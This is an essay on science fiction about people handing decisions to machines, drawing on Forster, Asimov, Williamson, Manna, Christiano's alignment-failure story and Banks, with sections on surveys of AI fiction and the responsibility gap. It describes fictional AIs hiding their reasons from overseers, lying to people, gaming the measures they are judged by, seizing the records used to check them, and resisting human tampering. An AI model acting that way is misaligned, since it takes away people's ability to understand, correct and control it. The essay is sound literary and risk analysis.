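# Fiction about handing human decisions to AI, and its effect on public understanding of AI risk

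## What are stories about delegated decisions, and how do they differ from stories of robot revolt?

Speculative fiction is set in worlds that deliberately differ from the real one, for example through a future technology, a changed history, or magic. Science fiction is its best-known branch, and artificial intelligence (AI) has been a regular subject of it for more than a century. In many of these stories, machines attack people. In others, people let a machine make a decision because it decides better or saves them trouble, then hand over more decisions until they cannot do without it. Some AI researchers worry that real societies could lose their influence over events in much the same way, without any attack, a thesis called gradual disempowerment.

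Isaac Asimov's *The Feeling of Power* (1958) is a compact example, set on a far-future Earth at war with Deneb. Computers steer the missiles and the other side's computers stop them, so neither side has gained anything in five years. Hardly anyone on Earth can still do arithmetic. When a low-grade technician named Myron Aub says that nine times seven is sixty-three, a congressman checks the answer on his pocket computer. Aub taught himself to multiply on paper by reconstructing ancient computers that humans had designed. Computers now design other computers, and the President of the Terrestrial Federation asks how anyone could know how one works. Even Aub is sure that seven times three is twenty-one because the computer has always given that answer.

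The generals take up his discovery at once because a manned missile would be lighter and cheaper than a computer-guided one, and men are easier to replace than computers. Aub kills himself. No machine in the story disobeys, schemes or speaks, and the officials still hold their offices and run the war. But their society has lost the knowledge it would need to do the machines' work or check it.

A *delegation story* is one in which people choose to hand decisions to a machine, usually in steps, and lose the ability to decide for themselves. A *revolt story* is one in which machines turn on people and take power by force. The difference lies in how control passes to the machines and has little to do with how well they behave. A machine may rebel with good intentions, and a disaster may happen under one that obeys perfectly.

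Many of the machines in delegation stories are *optimising systems*, which choose whatever scores best on a goal that people have given them. Because the machine has to be able to measure its progress, the goal is often a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what people want. For example, the number of road accidents is a proxy for road safety. The proxy works well enough if a system pursues it gently, by mending junctions and slowing lorries, but a system that pursues it hard could prevent every accident by stopping all traffic, which people don't want. A delegation story doesn't need an optimising system or a proxy, however. In Asimov's story, the computers do their sums correctly, and the harm comes from people forgetting how to do arithmetic themselves.

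Researchers use *AI risk* to mean the chance that AI systems do serious harm, from an unjust decision about one person to the death or permanent subjection of humanity. Part of that risk is *loss of control*, which means that people can no longer correct a system, overrule it or switch it off. This could happen because the system resists them. It can also happen without any resistance, if people depend on the system too heavily to switch it off or understand it too poorly to notice when they should.

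### Hard cases

The two kinds of story can overlap. In *Terminator 2* (1991), the American government has already removed humans from strategic defence decisions when Skynet, the defence computer, becomes self-aware and starts a nuclear war. Even the best-known revolt story therefore includes a hand-over of decisions to a machine. One way to sort such cases is to ask whether people would still have lost control if the machine had obeyed. If Skynet had not attacked, the operators who tried to shut it down would have succeeded. In "The Feeling of Power", people are helpless even though the machines never disobey.

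D. F. Jones's 1966 novel *Colossus*, filmed in 1970 as *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, combines a delegation story with a revolt story. A president hands command of his country's nuclear missiles to a computer that its engineers deliberately built so that nobody could get inside to alter it or shut it down. Colossus then discovers that the Soviet side has a machine of its own and demands a link between the two. When the governments cut that link, it launches missiles, and from then on it rules by threat. People handed over the decision about the missiles, but they lost their say over everything else only because of the threats. *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (2019) also connects the story to both types. It lists the film as a variation on the *Terminator* theme, and in the same sentence it matches the computer's goal of ending human conflict with that of the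 robots in Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands", a classic delegation story.

Pixar's *WALL-E* (2008) is a delegation story, though it looks at first like a revolt. The last human beings have spent seven centuries on a luxury spaceship whose machines carry, feed and entertain them. When the captain decides to return to Earth, the autopilot refuses and confines him to his quarters. It is following an order that the head of the company that built the ship recorded hundreds of years earlier. Even if it had obeyed the captain, the passengers would still hardly be able to walk, and the captain would still have to ask a computer what farming is. The loss of control in a delegation story need not be final. *WALL-E* ends well, with the captain getting to his feet and switching the autopilot off, and in Asimov's story people relearn long division.

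A story can show people living comfortably under machine control and still be a revolt story. Most people in *The Matrix* (1999) live ordinary lives inside a simulation and suspect nothing, but they live there because machines defeated humanity in a war before the film begins.

### A line of descent

The idea of a peaceful surrender to machines is older than that of a robot uprising. Samuel Butler, an English writer then farming sheep in New Zealand, described it in an 1863 letter to a newspaper. Slashdot's *161 Years Ago, a New Zealand Sheep Farmer Predicted AI Doom* quotes his prediction that human beings would become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man". Butler expected the machines to treat people kindly because they would need people to maintain and reproduce them. He used the idea in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), whose inhabitants have read a similar treatise and destroyed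 their more recent machines as a precaution.

In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909), a whole population lives underground in the care of one Machine. Stories of robot revolt took shape soon afterwards with Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot" and showed artificial workers rising against their makers. Stories about delegated decisions became established after the Second World War. In Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), robots protect people from every possible harm. He extended the story into *The Humanoids* a year later. In Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), four great Machines run the world's economy. He later wrote several stories about a giant computer called Multivac. In one of them, "Franchise" (1955), Multivac works out the result of an American presidential election after questioning a single voter.

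Kurt Vonnegut's first novel, *Player Piano* (1952), applied the pattern to work. A computer plans the economy, engineers and managers tend the machines, and nearly everyone else has an income and a washing machine but nothing useful to do. The uprising in the book is by people, and after they smash the machinery, some of them happily start repairing it. Ira Levin's *This Perfect Day* (1970) extended the pattern further into private life, with a central computer that decides where each person lives, what job they do and whether they may have children. It turns out that a small group of human programmers, living in luxury near the computer, has been steering it all along, which tests the definition in another way.

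A similar story appeared in Japan the same year, Shinichi Hoshi's *Voice Net* (1970). *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction* (Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues, 2022) describes its AI as made up of the telephone networks in ordinary buildings, giving people recommendations and maintaining a ratings economy much as internet platforms later did.

Fiction of the past three years includes both kinds of story. In Adrian Tchaikovsky's novel *Service Model* (2024), a robot valet travels through a country whose people left their labour and service to machines, and whose society has since fallen apart. *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning* (2025) is a revolt story in which a rogue AI seizes one nuclear arsenal after another. In two other recent works, unlike most older delegation stories, an institution has delegated one kind of decision, and most of the people harmed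 never agreed to it. In Laila Lalami's novel *The Dream Hotel* (2025), the authorities detain a woman because an algorithm, drawing partly on data from her dreams, predicts that she will harm her husband. In the film *Mercy* (2026), a detective who had himself championed the AI court has ninety minutes to persuade an AI judge that he did not murder his wife. The systems in these two works decide individual cases, whereas Forster's and Williamson's machines look after everybody.

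### From ease to obsolescence

The most widely used classification of AI narratives comes from *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019). Cave and Dihal surveyed 300 works of fiction and nonfiction and found four hopes about AI, each paired with a fear.

| Hope | Fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: much longer lives | Inhumanity: losing one's identity |
| Ease: a life free of work | Obsolescence: becoming redundant |
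| Gratification: AI that fulfils one's desires | Alienation: people becoming redundant to each other |
| Dominance: power over others | Uprising: AI turning against people |

Cave and Dihal write that the members of each pair are "mediated by the notion of control". People welcome a machine that takes over work as long as they can still direct it, and fear the same machine doing the same work once they cannot. The pairs suit fiction well because a plot can move from the left-hand column to the right without introducing a new machine.

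Revolt stories mostly belong in the bottom row. A government or a company builds a machine to gain power over its rivals, and the machine takes the power for itself. Delegation stories belong in the second row, which runs from ease to obsolescence. Vonnegut's displaced workers fit it exactly. The other stories require a slightly broader definition of ease, because Cave and Dihal define it as freedom from *work*, and people in Levin or Williamson mainly give up the effort of making decisions. But deciding is also tiring work, and a person whose decisions nobody needs is redundant in a deeper sense than one who has lost a job. Some delegation stories also extend into the third row. Forster's characters live alone in their cells with every want supplied, and have become redundant to each other as well as to the Machine.

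*Colossus* is hard to classify because it combines the desire for dominance with the desire for ease. The president wants an unbeatable deterrent, and he also wants never again to have to decide whether to use it.

### How common is each kind?

None of the larger counts of AI in science fiction separates delegation stories from revolt stories. They sort machines by shape, role, motive or how the audience is meant to feel about them, and each gives only indirect evidence on the question.

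Many people think that revolt dominates the screen. *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* states that most shows about AI failure follow the *Terminator* pattern, in which a machine wakes up and tries to destroy humanity, but it gives no tally. Peiro, Loup and Aroles (2025) provide better evidence in *The Fictional Archetypes of AI*. They searched the Internet Movie Database (IMDb) for films about robots and artificial intelligence and collected 565 pages of synopses for the 113 they found. They then used a program to group passages by the words that occur together in them. The largest of the six groups, which they named "antagonist", contained 27 per cent of the text that the program could classify. Its typical words are *gun*, *shoot*, *door* and *run*, and much of its text comes from the *Terminator* films. Another 22 per cent was in the "support" group, largely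 from *Star Wars*, where machines help people to fight.

Two smaller groups are closest to delegation. "Rule" (12 per cent) concerns systems that dictate what people do, and "institution" (8 per cent) concerns computers built into governments and armies. But "rule" consists mainly of the *Matrix* films, which are revolt stories, and "institution" includes *Colossus*. The percentages are also shares of text, not of films. A long chase takes more words to summarise than a slow change of habits, so the method probably gives more weight to violent plots.

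For his blog series *Untold AI* (2018), the designer Christopher Noessel compiled a list of 120 films and television programmes, the earliest from the 1920s. He started with examples suggested by a workshop of about eight people and added titles from Wikipedia and IMDb. Noessel reports that American companies were involved in 103 of them. He scored each from −2, very negative about AI, to +2, very positive. The average was slightly below zero, which is milder than the popular image of killer robots would suggest, though the scores rest on one man's judgement. A negative score also doesn't necessarily indicate a revolt, since a bleak story about delegated decisions would score low too. Few of the titles open on a society managed by machines. The clearest examples are *Alphaville*, *Logan's Run*, *Psycho-Pass: The Movie* and *WALL-E*.

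Noessel has a plausible explanation for the shortage. Machines make convenient villains because a studio can have audiences hate them without insulting any country or creed. A benevolent superintelligence gives a scriptwriter little to write about, since everything in its world works. He adds that narrow AI, meaning software that does one kind of task, may be under-represented in his data because it is easy to miss in the background. Delegation stories tend to begin with this kind of background software.

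A survey that counts robots can miss stories about delegated decisions. *Position* (2024), a paper criticising inflated claims about AI, cites a 2021 study by Saffari and colleagues of the 134 highest-rated science-fiction films on IMDb. Of the 108 AI robots in that study, 74 had a humanoid shape. A survey of this kind may leave out a system like Multivac, which has no robot body and does not move around.

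Osawa and colleagues studied a sample drawn mostly from print. They asked seven specialists from the Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers of Japan (six critics and a novelist) to help choose 115 fictional AIs. Of these, 93 first appeared in novels and only seven in films; 55 came from Japan and 52 from the United States. Statistical clustering sorted them into four types. There were 46 humanlike AIs, 26 "buddies" such as intelligent vehicles, 18 simple machines, and 25 examples of "infrastructure", meaning networked systems with little physical presence that most often manage facilities. People in delegation stories typically come to depend on infrastructure, but this type also includes Skynet, so the 25 cannot be taken as a count of delegation stories.

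The proportions also don't show how often each type appears in fiction generally, because the specialists chose AIs for variety and influence and kept only the original where several were similar. The oldest AI in their sample dates from 1912 and the oldest of the infrastructure type from 1970, so the sample omits Forster's Machine of 1909, which is clearly infrastructure.

The largest count, in *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), is of motives. The study, which asked whether science fiction can help improve robots' behaviour, used a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) to label the reasons for bad decisions by AIs and robots in 13,058 moments from 783 works. The most frequent reason was a misinterpreted instruction, at 14.8 per cent, followed by utilitarian calculation at 14.6 per cent and conflicting goals at 11.9 per cent. Self-preservation accounted for 5.1 per cent and self-interest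 for 0.3 per cent. If those labels are roughly right, fictional machines go wrong far more often because of how they pursue a task than because they want to save or advance themselves, and systems that optimise for a badly chosen proxy are more common than the popularity of the *Terminator* suggests. But stories with the same label can have very different plots. A machine that misreads an order to keep the peace may smother people with care, as Williamson's robots do, or aim missiles at them.

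## How does control pass from people to machines in these stories?

Most of the plot in a delegation story is about which decision people give up first, what persuades them, and when they find that they can't take it back. A label for the machine's motive leaves out this sequence. Six works from 1909 to 2021 cover most of the variety. Two are about machines that look after people, three are about machines that run an economy, and one is about a piece of jewellery.

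### Machines that look after people

*The Machine Stops* (Forster, 1909) begins long after people have handed control to the Machine, a single worldwide system of tubes, wires and artificial air. Vashti, who lectures on music history, lives underground in a small hexagonal room with an armchair, a reading-desk and many buttons. Through the Machine, she can summon food, a bath, a doctor or any of several thousand acquaintances without standing up. A Book lists the button to press in every situation.

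The first steps appear only in asides. People stopped travelling to things once the system could bring things to them, and they accepted a blurred picture and a voice in place of company because these were "good enough". Each change saved trouble but took away something hard to measure. By Vashti's time the Machine and its committees decide where people live, whether they may have children and when they may die. Vashti sometimes asks for euthanasia after a lecture has gone badly, but the rules don't allow deaths to outnumber births. She can't even have a smaller bed, because a second size would mean altering the Machine all over the world.

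In Forster's "The Machine Stops", people have lost both physical strength and technical knowledge. When a passenger on his way to an air-ship drops his Book, he feels the muscles of his arm to find out how they failed him instead of picking it up. The authorities examine every infant at birth and kill those who promise to be strong, on the grounds that an athlete could never be happy in a small room. Forster writes that people served the Machine year by year "with increased efficiency and decreased intelligence". The engineers who understood the whole Machine left full directions when they died, but each of their successors mastered only a portion of them.

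People lose their last way out during the story. Vashti's son Kuno trains his legs by pacing a railway platform, then climbs a forgotten ventilation shaft. At the top he finds ferns, hills and a living woman before the Machine's repair apparatus drags him back down. In the years that follow, the Central Committee abolishes the respirators that people need on the surface. Hardly anyone objects, because advanced thinkers already consider such trips vulgar.

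The Machine then begins to fail in small ways. Sighs spoil the music, the bath water stinks and the poetry machine produces bad rhymes. Vashti complains to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus and threatens to go to the Central Committee, but learns that it accepts complaints only through the Committee of the Mending Apparatus. People get used to each defect in turn, but they can't get used to going without sleep, so there is an outcry when the beds stop appearing. The Committee then admits that the Mending Apparatus itself needs mending. Officials ask the inhabitants of Sumatra to learn how the central power station in France works.

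In Forster's story, humanity's position becomes hopeless when the last person who understands the whole Machine dies, though nobody in the story remarks on it. The narrator dates the collapse from a later event, the failure of the beds. The collapse doesn't end the species, because exiles are alive on the surface. Kuno dies believing that they will never start the Machine again, while his mother expects some fool to do it tomorrow.

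Forster's characters drift into dependence on machines, but in Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (*Astounding Science Fiction*, 1947; reprinted in Sam Moskowitz's *Doorway Into Time*), the handover begins with a sales offer. Underhill sells clumsy household androids in a small town, and his own clears away a dinner that nobody has eaten. Then a company staffed entirely by slim black robots, called humanoids, opens a branch nearby and offers a free trial. Underhill's wife Aurora accepts while he is at work. The family therefore gives up decisions about housework first, and the case for doing so is very strong. Within a day the humanoid has cleaned the house, given their daughter a music lesson, done Aurora's hair and cooked the most elaborate meal Underhill can remember.

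Everything later follows from the humanoids' one rule, the Prime Directive, which is "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm". When guarding conflicts with obeying, guarding takes priority. The humanoids help the police and plan to take over all driving because people drive too dangerously. They fit doors and windows that only a humanoid can open. They take away Aurora's stove and needles, and also her novels, because these deal with unhappy people in dangerous situations. Finally they take her sweets, because the slightest excess weight shortens life. They replace her son's football with soft plastic toys. Her daughter is allowed to keep playing the violin but gives it up because she will never be as good as her teacher, however hard she practises.

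In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands," people have a formal right to refuse the humanoids but little practical chance to do so. The humanoid in Underhill's kitchen says it would leave if his wife, Aurora, asked, and full service begins only after a household's owner signs over his property. But Underhill sells androids, and his customers now want refunds, his bank calls in its loans, and the judges already have humanoid assistants. A few days after he refuses to sign, a bulldozer is pushing in the walls of his agency.

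The couple's lodger, Sledge, turns out to have invented the humanoids. A war fought with his own discovery had killed almost everything on his planet, and he wanted machines that no general or politician could misuse, so he built their central brain to resist all human tampering. Years later he saw how empty people's lives had become and tried to change the rule, but the humanoids overpowered him. Sledge took the irreversible step in Williamson's story on a distant planet some fifty years before the free trial, and he meant it as a safety measure.

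Sledge and Underhill secretly build a weapon to destroy the central brain. The humanoids have known about it from the start and let the two men finish because they want the device as a source of power. They operate on Sledge's brain and claim to have removed a tumour. Underhill knows this is a lie, and on the drive home he hurriedly assures the machine beside him that he is perfectly happy and needs no operation.

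### Machines that run an economy

In *I, Robot*, Asimov (1950) moved the hand-over from the household to the world economy. In "The Evitable Conflict", set in 2052, four Machines, one for each region of the Earth, direct what is made and where. People have weightier reasons than comfort to trust the Machines, which have ended unemployment, famine and, apparently, war. Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, explains that people follow the Machines' directions because "it was the wisest course and men knew it". As a result, it hardly matters now who owns a factory.

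But Byerley has noticed some small errors. World Steel has produced 20,000 long tons too much, the Mexican Canal is two months behind schedule, the mercury mines at Almaden are falling short, and a hydroponics plant at Tientsin is laying off workers. He asks the research director of the company responsible for the Machines to check them, and the director replies that no human being could. Mathematicians had spent years on a brain that could help them design a more complicated one, and after ten such steps the Machines had passed "beyond the possibility of detailed human control". When Byerley puts the steel figures to the Machine itself, it answers that the matter admits of no explanation. A Deseret News (2026) magazine article that opens with this plot describes the Machines as "starting to glitch", and Byerley also begins by looking for a fault.

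He comes to suspect sabotage by the Society for Humanity, an anti-Machine movement to which several of the executives involved belong. Susan Calvin, a specialist in robot behaviour, works out that the Machines are working correctly. They may not let people come to harm, and they have concluded that humanity would suffer without them. They are therefore easing their opponents out of influential posts, with as little damage as possible, and hiding the reason to avoid causing resentment. When an executive ignores an instruction, the Machine takes his tendency to disobey into account and adjusts the next instruction so that his disobedience produces the result it intended. Asimov's Machines can therefore leave people free to disobey, whereas Forster's authorities had to abolish respirators and Williamson's humanoids had to confiscate tools.

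The story doesn't say when this became permanent. It most likely happened at one of the ten design steps, because after that step nobody could tell whether the Machines were malfunctioning or following a policy.

Marshall Brain, the founder of HowStuffWorks, published the short novel *Manna* online in 2003. In the story, the takeover begins on 17 May 2010 at a hamburger restaurant in Cary, North Carolina, when a program called Manna starts telling the staff through headsets what to do next. People still wipe the tables, but Manna does the manager's job. It gives each worker one short instruction at a time, and the worker carries it out and says "OK". The restaurant becomes cleaner and faster, and the owner spends less on managers.

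Other chains buy Manna because they can't compete with restaurants that have it. The Manna systems then share records, so a worker fired by one can't get a job under another. This record sharing is the best candidate for the point of no return, because until then a worker could at least leave one employer for another. Once robots can see well enough to do the physical work, the system no longer needs the workers either. The government houses them in cheap dormitories. Brain's narrator has watched robots put one up in a week, and other robots turn back anyone who wanders too far. A visitor tells him, "Robots control the humans, rather than vice versa." Most of these people could still do their old jobs, but they have lost their bargaining power because no employer has a use for them.

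The visitor comes from the Australia Project, the second of the book's two futures, where everyone has an equal share in the robots and lives in comfort. The narrator moves there and receives an implant that links his nervous system to a computer network. When he wakes from the operation he notices no difference, because the device at first passes every signal straight through. In time it can move his body for him and stop him if he is about to attack someone. This is a far more intimate transfer of control than anything at the restaurant, yet the book presents it as liberation. Brain evidently cared more about who owns the machines than about how much people delegate to them.

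"Another (outer) alignment failure story", the most recent of the six works, is barely fiction. It has no characters or dialogue and reads like an informal history of the near future. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people actually want), published it online in 2021. In the story, businesses begin by giving AI systems work whose results are easy to judge, the systems learn to produce results that people rate highly, and everyone gets richer. The failure is "outer" because the systems pursue the wrong measure, which people gave them, rather than a secret goal of their own.

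When a system in Christiano's story games its measure by making a bad result look good, people notice, improve the measure and set other AI systems to help with checking. They also learn to judge results over longer periods. Each repair fixes the problem that prompted it, but the pressure to game the measure remains, and the world gets harder to understand without AI advice. Many people find this frightening, but they continue because a country that stopped would soon be poorer than its neighbours and unable to defend itself. Eventually the systems seize the cameras and records that people use to judge them and prevent anyone from interfering. The results then look excellent whatever is really happening.

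Force enters the story at that point, near the end, so it is close to a story of revolt. It is still a story about delegation, because the systems are doing what people trained them to do, and people had lost the ability to judge the outcome some time before anyone stopped them from trying. Christiano added that society copes more competently in the story than he expects it to in reality, and that the outcome is also worse than he expects.

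### One person and one adviser

In "The Whispering Earring" (2012), a very short story that Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, posted on his blog, the wearer takes advice from a magical earring rather than a computer, and no employers, rivals or governments are involved. When someone first puts the earring on, it advises them to take it off. If they ignore this, it never repeats the suggestion, and from then on it tells them what would make them happiest. It begins with large decisions, such as a choice of career, then moves on to bedtimes and breakfast. Finally it directs the movements of single muscles with hisses and clicks, which the wearer learns to follow by reflex.

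The advice is never wrong. No recorded wearer regretted following it, and those who ignored it always regretted doing so. Wearers usually ended their lives rich and well loved, with large families. The priests who prepared their bodies for burial found that the neocortex, the part of the brain most involved in deliberate thought, had wasted away.

In this story the proxy never diverges from the aim, at least as the wearers would have described it. They wanted to be happy and they were. Alexander leaves it to the reader whether a life still belongs to a person when an earring runs it through their reflexes. The point of no return is also hard to place. A visiting sage wears the earring for two hours, questions it closely, takes it off without difficulty and advises the city to bury it in its deepest vault. The danger therefore begins somewhere between two hours and a lifetime of wear, but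 a wearer would have trouble noticing when, because the part of the brain that could notice is the part that shrinks.

### The recurring mechanisms

The same few mechanisms move these plots along, in different combinations.

| Work | Machine decides better | Those who refuse fall behind | Skill decays | Proxy parts from aim | Means of refusal disappear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The Machine Stops" | At first | No | Yes | Partly | Yes |
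| "With Folded Hands" | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| "The Evitable Conflict" | Yes | Yes | Partly | Disputed | Yes |
| *Manna* | Yes | Yes | Hardly | Yes | Yes |
| "The Whispering Earring" | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| "Another (outer) alignment failure story" | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |

All six stories need a machine that decides better than people do, or seems to, because otherwise nobody would start handing decisions to it. For the same reason, the stories don't need a villain, though this leaves open whom a reader should blame.

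In stories without competition, such as Forster's and Alexander's, the characters have to be complacent or the plot would stop. Vashti laughs when her son tells her that the Machine is failing. In stories with competition, the characters can recognize the danger and still lose control. Underhill dislikes the humanoids from the first afternoon and loses his business anyway, and in Christiano's story a large part of the public is worried throughout. A warning would have helped Vashti, but it would not have been enough for Underhill, who needed a bank that would keep lending to him.

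The column on skill covers two different situations. Forster's people and Alexander's wearers have lost skills they once had, and practice might bring those skills back, as it does for Kuno on his platform. In "The Evitable Conflict", nobody ever had the skill to check the Machines. After ten generations of design, they were too complicated for their makers to follow, and no amount of practice would have enabled the research director to understand them. The people in Christiano's story can't check their AI either, so they use more AI to watch it.

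A rule written as a proxy for a human aim can stop serving that aim even if the rule never changes. Williamson's Sledge wanted people to be safe and happy, and he wrote a rule very close to that. The humanoids pursue safety by removing whatever could hurt anybody, and when this makes people miserable, they alter the people. In *Manna*, the restaurant's owner wants a well-run restaurant and gets one, but the trouble is that thousands of other owners want the same. In Forster's story, people gradually adopt the proxy as their aim, and "progress" comes to mean the progress of the Machine.

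How a machine takes control also depends on whether it applies its rule to each person or to humanity as a whole. Asimov's First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or to let one come to harm. Troynovant's *Perfect Servants*, an essay comparing Asimov's Machines with Williamson's humanoids, points out that the humanoids' rule has the same basic requirements, yet the resulting worlds are very different. The humanoids must protect every individual, so they can't let a ten-year-old keep his pocketknife. Because the Machines protect humanity as a whole, they can ignore such small risks and occasionally damage someone's career.

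### An illustration: the price of taking a decision back

Skill decay is the clearest example of how a series of sensible steps can turn into a trap. The figures below are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

A person answers a certain kind of question correctly 80% of the time, and a system answers it correctly 90% of the time. She defers to the system because it is 10 percentage points more accurate. Her own accuracy then falls by 5 points with each year she goes without practice.

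| Years of deferring | Person alone | System | Price of taking control back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 90% | 10 points |
| 1 | 75% | 90% | 15 points |
| 2 | 70% | 90% | 20 points |
| 3 | 65% | 90% | 25 points |
| 4 | 60% | 90% | 30 points |

After *t* years the system outscores her by 90 − (80 − 5*t*), or 10 + 5*t*, points. The system hasn't improved, so the gap grows only because she gets worse. Even so, she would have done worse in any one of those years by answering for herself.

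Now suppose the system's true accuracy has fallen to 70% by the end of the fourth year, perhaps because the questions have changed since its makers tested it. She would get only 60% right on her own, so she would still lose 10 points if she stopped using it, the same as at the beginning. But she could get 80% right alone when she started using the system, and now she gets 70% with it. If everyone has followed the same path, everyone is worse off than at the start, and nobody would gain by stopping tomorrow.

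She may also fail to notice that the system has become less accurate. Suppose the questions have yes-or-no answers and that she and the system make mistakes independently. If she is right with probability *p* and the system with probability *s*, they disagree with probability *p*(1 − *s*) + *s*(1 − *p*). If her accuracy is 60% and the system's falls from 90% to 70%, the rate of disagreement rises only from 42% to 46%. At her old accuracy of 80%, it would have risen from 26% to 38%. Her loss of skill therefore means that she would do worse without the system, and it also makes her less likely to notice a decline that might have prompted her to stop using it.

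Whether she is stuck for good depends on how fast she can relearn. If each year of practice restores 5 points, she does 10 points worse in her first year without the system than if she had stayed with it at 70%, and 5 points worse in her second. She matches it in the third year, then does 5 points better in the fourth and 10 in the fifth. She therefore breaks even after five years and is ahead from the sixth. Someone with savings and patience could wait that long, but Underhill, whose bank wants its money now, could not. This is how competition can make a slow recovery impossible. If the system had stayed at 90%, relearning would never have left her ahead by this measure, and only the chance that the system might slip later would justify it.

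The model is crude. It leaves out the option of answering first and consulting the system afterwards, which would keep her in practice but lose most of the time saved. It also treats accuracy as the only thing that matters, and only evidence could show whether real skills fade at anything like this rate.

### When machines govern well

Iain M. Banks described the opposite outcome in his Culture novels, published between 1987 and 2012. The Culture is an enormous spacefaring society in which superintelligent AIs called Minds run the starships and the artificial worlds where most people live. It has no money and hardly any laws. People live for centuries, change sex if they want, and spend their time on parties, love affairs, games, scholarship and sport. The Minds make nearly all the decisions that keep the society running, and no human could do their work or check it.

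*Look to Windward* (2000) can be read as a reply to the girl who gave up the violin. A composer asks the Mind that runs his adopted world whether it could write a symphony as good as his. The Mind says it could, but points out that people still spend days climbing a mountain, knowing that others may have flown to the summit for a picnic. People in the novel also raft down rivers of lava for fun, which Williamson's humanoids would have forbidden, and some of them decline to keep the mental back-up that would restore them after an accident.

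Two of the mechanisms are largely missing from these novels. The Minds like people, enjoy their company and understand what they want, so they don't maximise a fixed measure as a proxy for it. People can also leave. When the Culture votes to go to war in *Consider Phlebas* (1987), a large faction opposed to the war breaks away, and nobody hunts it down. Many people practise difficult skills for pleasure, though nothing depends on whether they succeed.

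Banks also presented the opposing view. The main character of *Consider Phlebas* fights against the Culture because he believes that its machines have taken over from its people. In *The Player of Games* (1988), the Culture's best game-player travels to a brutal empire to play in its great tournament, and learns afterwards that the machines had manipulated him into going as part of a plan to bring the empire down. He comes home to a pleasant life, but he did not understand the most important thing he ever did until it was over.

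Readers who object to losing control only because of what may follow can accept the Culture as a good ending. That depends on the Minds being kind and staying kind, which Banks, as the author, could simply decide. If a reader thinks people ought to direct their own future even when they do it worse, the Culture involves the same loss as Williamson's story, although the Minds treat people more politely.

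"The Evitable Conflict" divides readers along the same line. Byerley is horrified to learn that humanity has lost its say in its own future. Calvin replies that it never had one, because people were always at the mercy of economic forces and the struggle for scarce resources. Now machines that understand those forces are looking after people, and the wars once thought inevitable have become avoidable, or "evitable", as the title puts it. LitCharts' *The Evitable Conflict*, a study guide, leans towards Calvin's view. It reads the whole book as teaching that people who govern themselves often end up in violence that hurts only them.

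Much in the text supports this reading. The Machines harm very few people, and only slightly. *I, Robot* also contains an odd piece of evidence for it, which is Calvin's belief that Byerley is a robot passing for a man. If she is right, a robot has already taken over the top post in government without anyone noticing, and has been an excellent Co-ordinator.

Her argument has a weak step, though. Markets and droughts limit what people can do, but only the Machines predict resistance and allow for it. People can also study a market and sometimes change how it works, whereas the Machines hide their reasons from the people they steer. The happy reading requires trusting a system nobody can examine, on the word of one expert who openly prefers robots to human beings. The 2004 film *I, Robot* borrowed the idea of a central computer that takes charge of humanity to protect it, and turned it into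 a revolt story with robots fighting in the streets.

Kirkus Reviews' *The Humanoids* calls the ending of Williamson's "With Folded Hands" chilling and finds the sequel, a novel, more hopeful. The novel's hero does end up at peace with the humanoids, but only after a machine has worked on his mind. In the first story, Underhill tells the humanoids he is happy because he fears they will operate on his brain.

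## Whom do the stories hold responsible when a machine decides?

Sledge, who invented the humanoids in "With Folded Hands", knows that they are his fault. Few stories about handing decisions to machines have such a clear culprit. When harm results from a long series of reasonable decisions to delegate, it is easy to confuse who caused it, who could have prevented it, and who must answer for it by explaining, paying or being punished. These can be three different people, and sometimes nobody fits any of these descriptions.

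Gordon R. Dickson's *Computers Don't Argue* (1965) is a story told through letters, punched cards and official forms. A book club sends Walter Child a damaged copy of Kipling's *Kim*. He returns it and gets *Kidnapped*, by Robert Louis Stevenson, which he never ordered. He returns that too, but the club's computer keeps billing him for $4.98. A collection agency takes over the debt, and the case reaches a court that also keeps its records by computer. The machines there turn an unpaid bill for *Kidnapped* into a conviction for kidnapping Stevenson. Because Stevenson is dead, the crime becomes murder and the sentence is death. Child's lawyer understands what has happened, and the governor signs a pardon, but the state's message system sends it back because it lacks the right form. The pardon comes with a notice that it needs the signature of the governor's superior and that he may face prosecution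 without it. The story ends there, and the execution presumably goes ahead.

Child dies because of a chain of small errors, most of them made by machines, and nobody meant to hurt him. Many people could have prevented his death. A clerk at the book club could have read his letters, and the designers of the court's system could have included a simple way to reopen a case. Yet none of them answers for his death. The only people called to account are Child, who owed nothing, and the governor, who was trying to save him.

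### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think real machines could cause harm for which nobody can fairly be blamed, which they call a *responsibility gap*. Andreas Matthias, then at the University of Kassel's computing centre, named the idea in his 2004 paper *The responsibility gap*. His argument has five premises.

1. People can justly take the blame for an outcome only if they had control over it. They must have known the relevant facts and been free to act differently.
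2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has that control. The manual tells the operator what the machine will do, so the operator answers for the results while it works as described, and the manufacturer answers when it doesn't.
3. A learning machine changes its own rules during use, in response to surroundings that its maker never saw. Neither maker nor operator can predict what it will do in a particular case.
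4. Often nobody can supervise it either. It may work too fast, it may have better information than the supervisor, or its owners may have installed it precisely because no expert was available.
5. People will not give such machines up, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.

So learning machines will do some harm that no one had enough control over to deserve the blame. Matthias thought that a society must either face this responsibility gap or stop using the machines, which he considered unrealistic.

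Matthias uses mostly everyday examples. A man who burns his house down with a candle is at fault, unless the candle exploded, in which case the manufacturer is. In another example, the lifts in an office tower learn from the building's traffic, and one of them leaves an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses a meeting and his company loses a great deal of money. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had changed its own settings since the sale, so nobody at the factory could have foreseen the failure. Matthias imagined a similar defence for a robot dog that learns to save battery power by galloping and then runs into a child.

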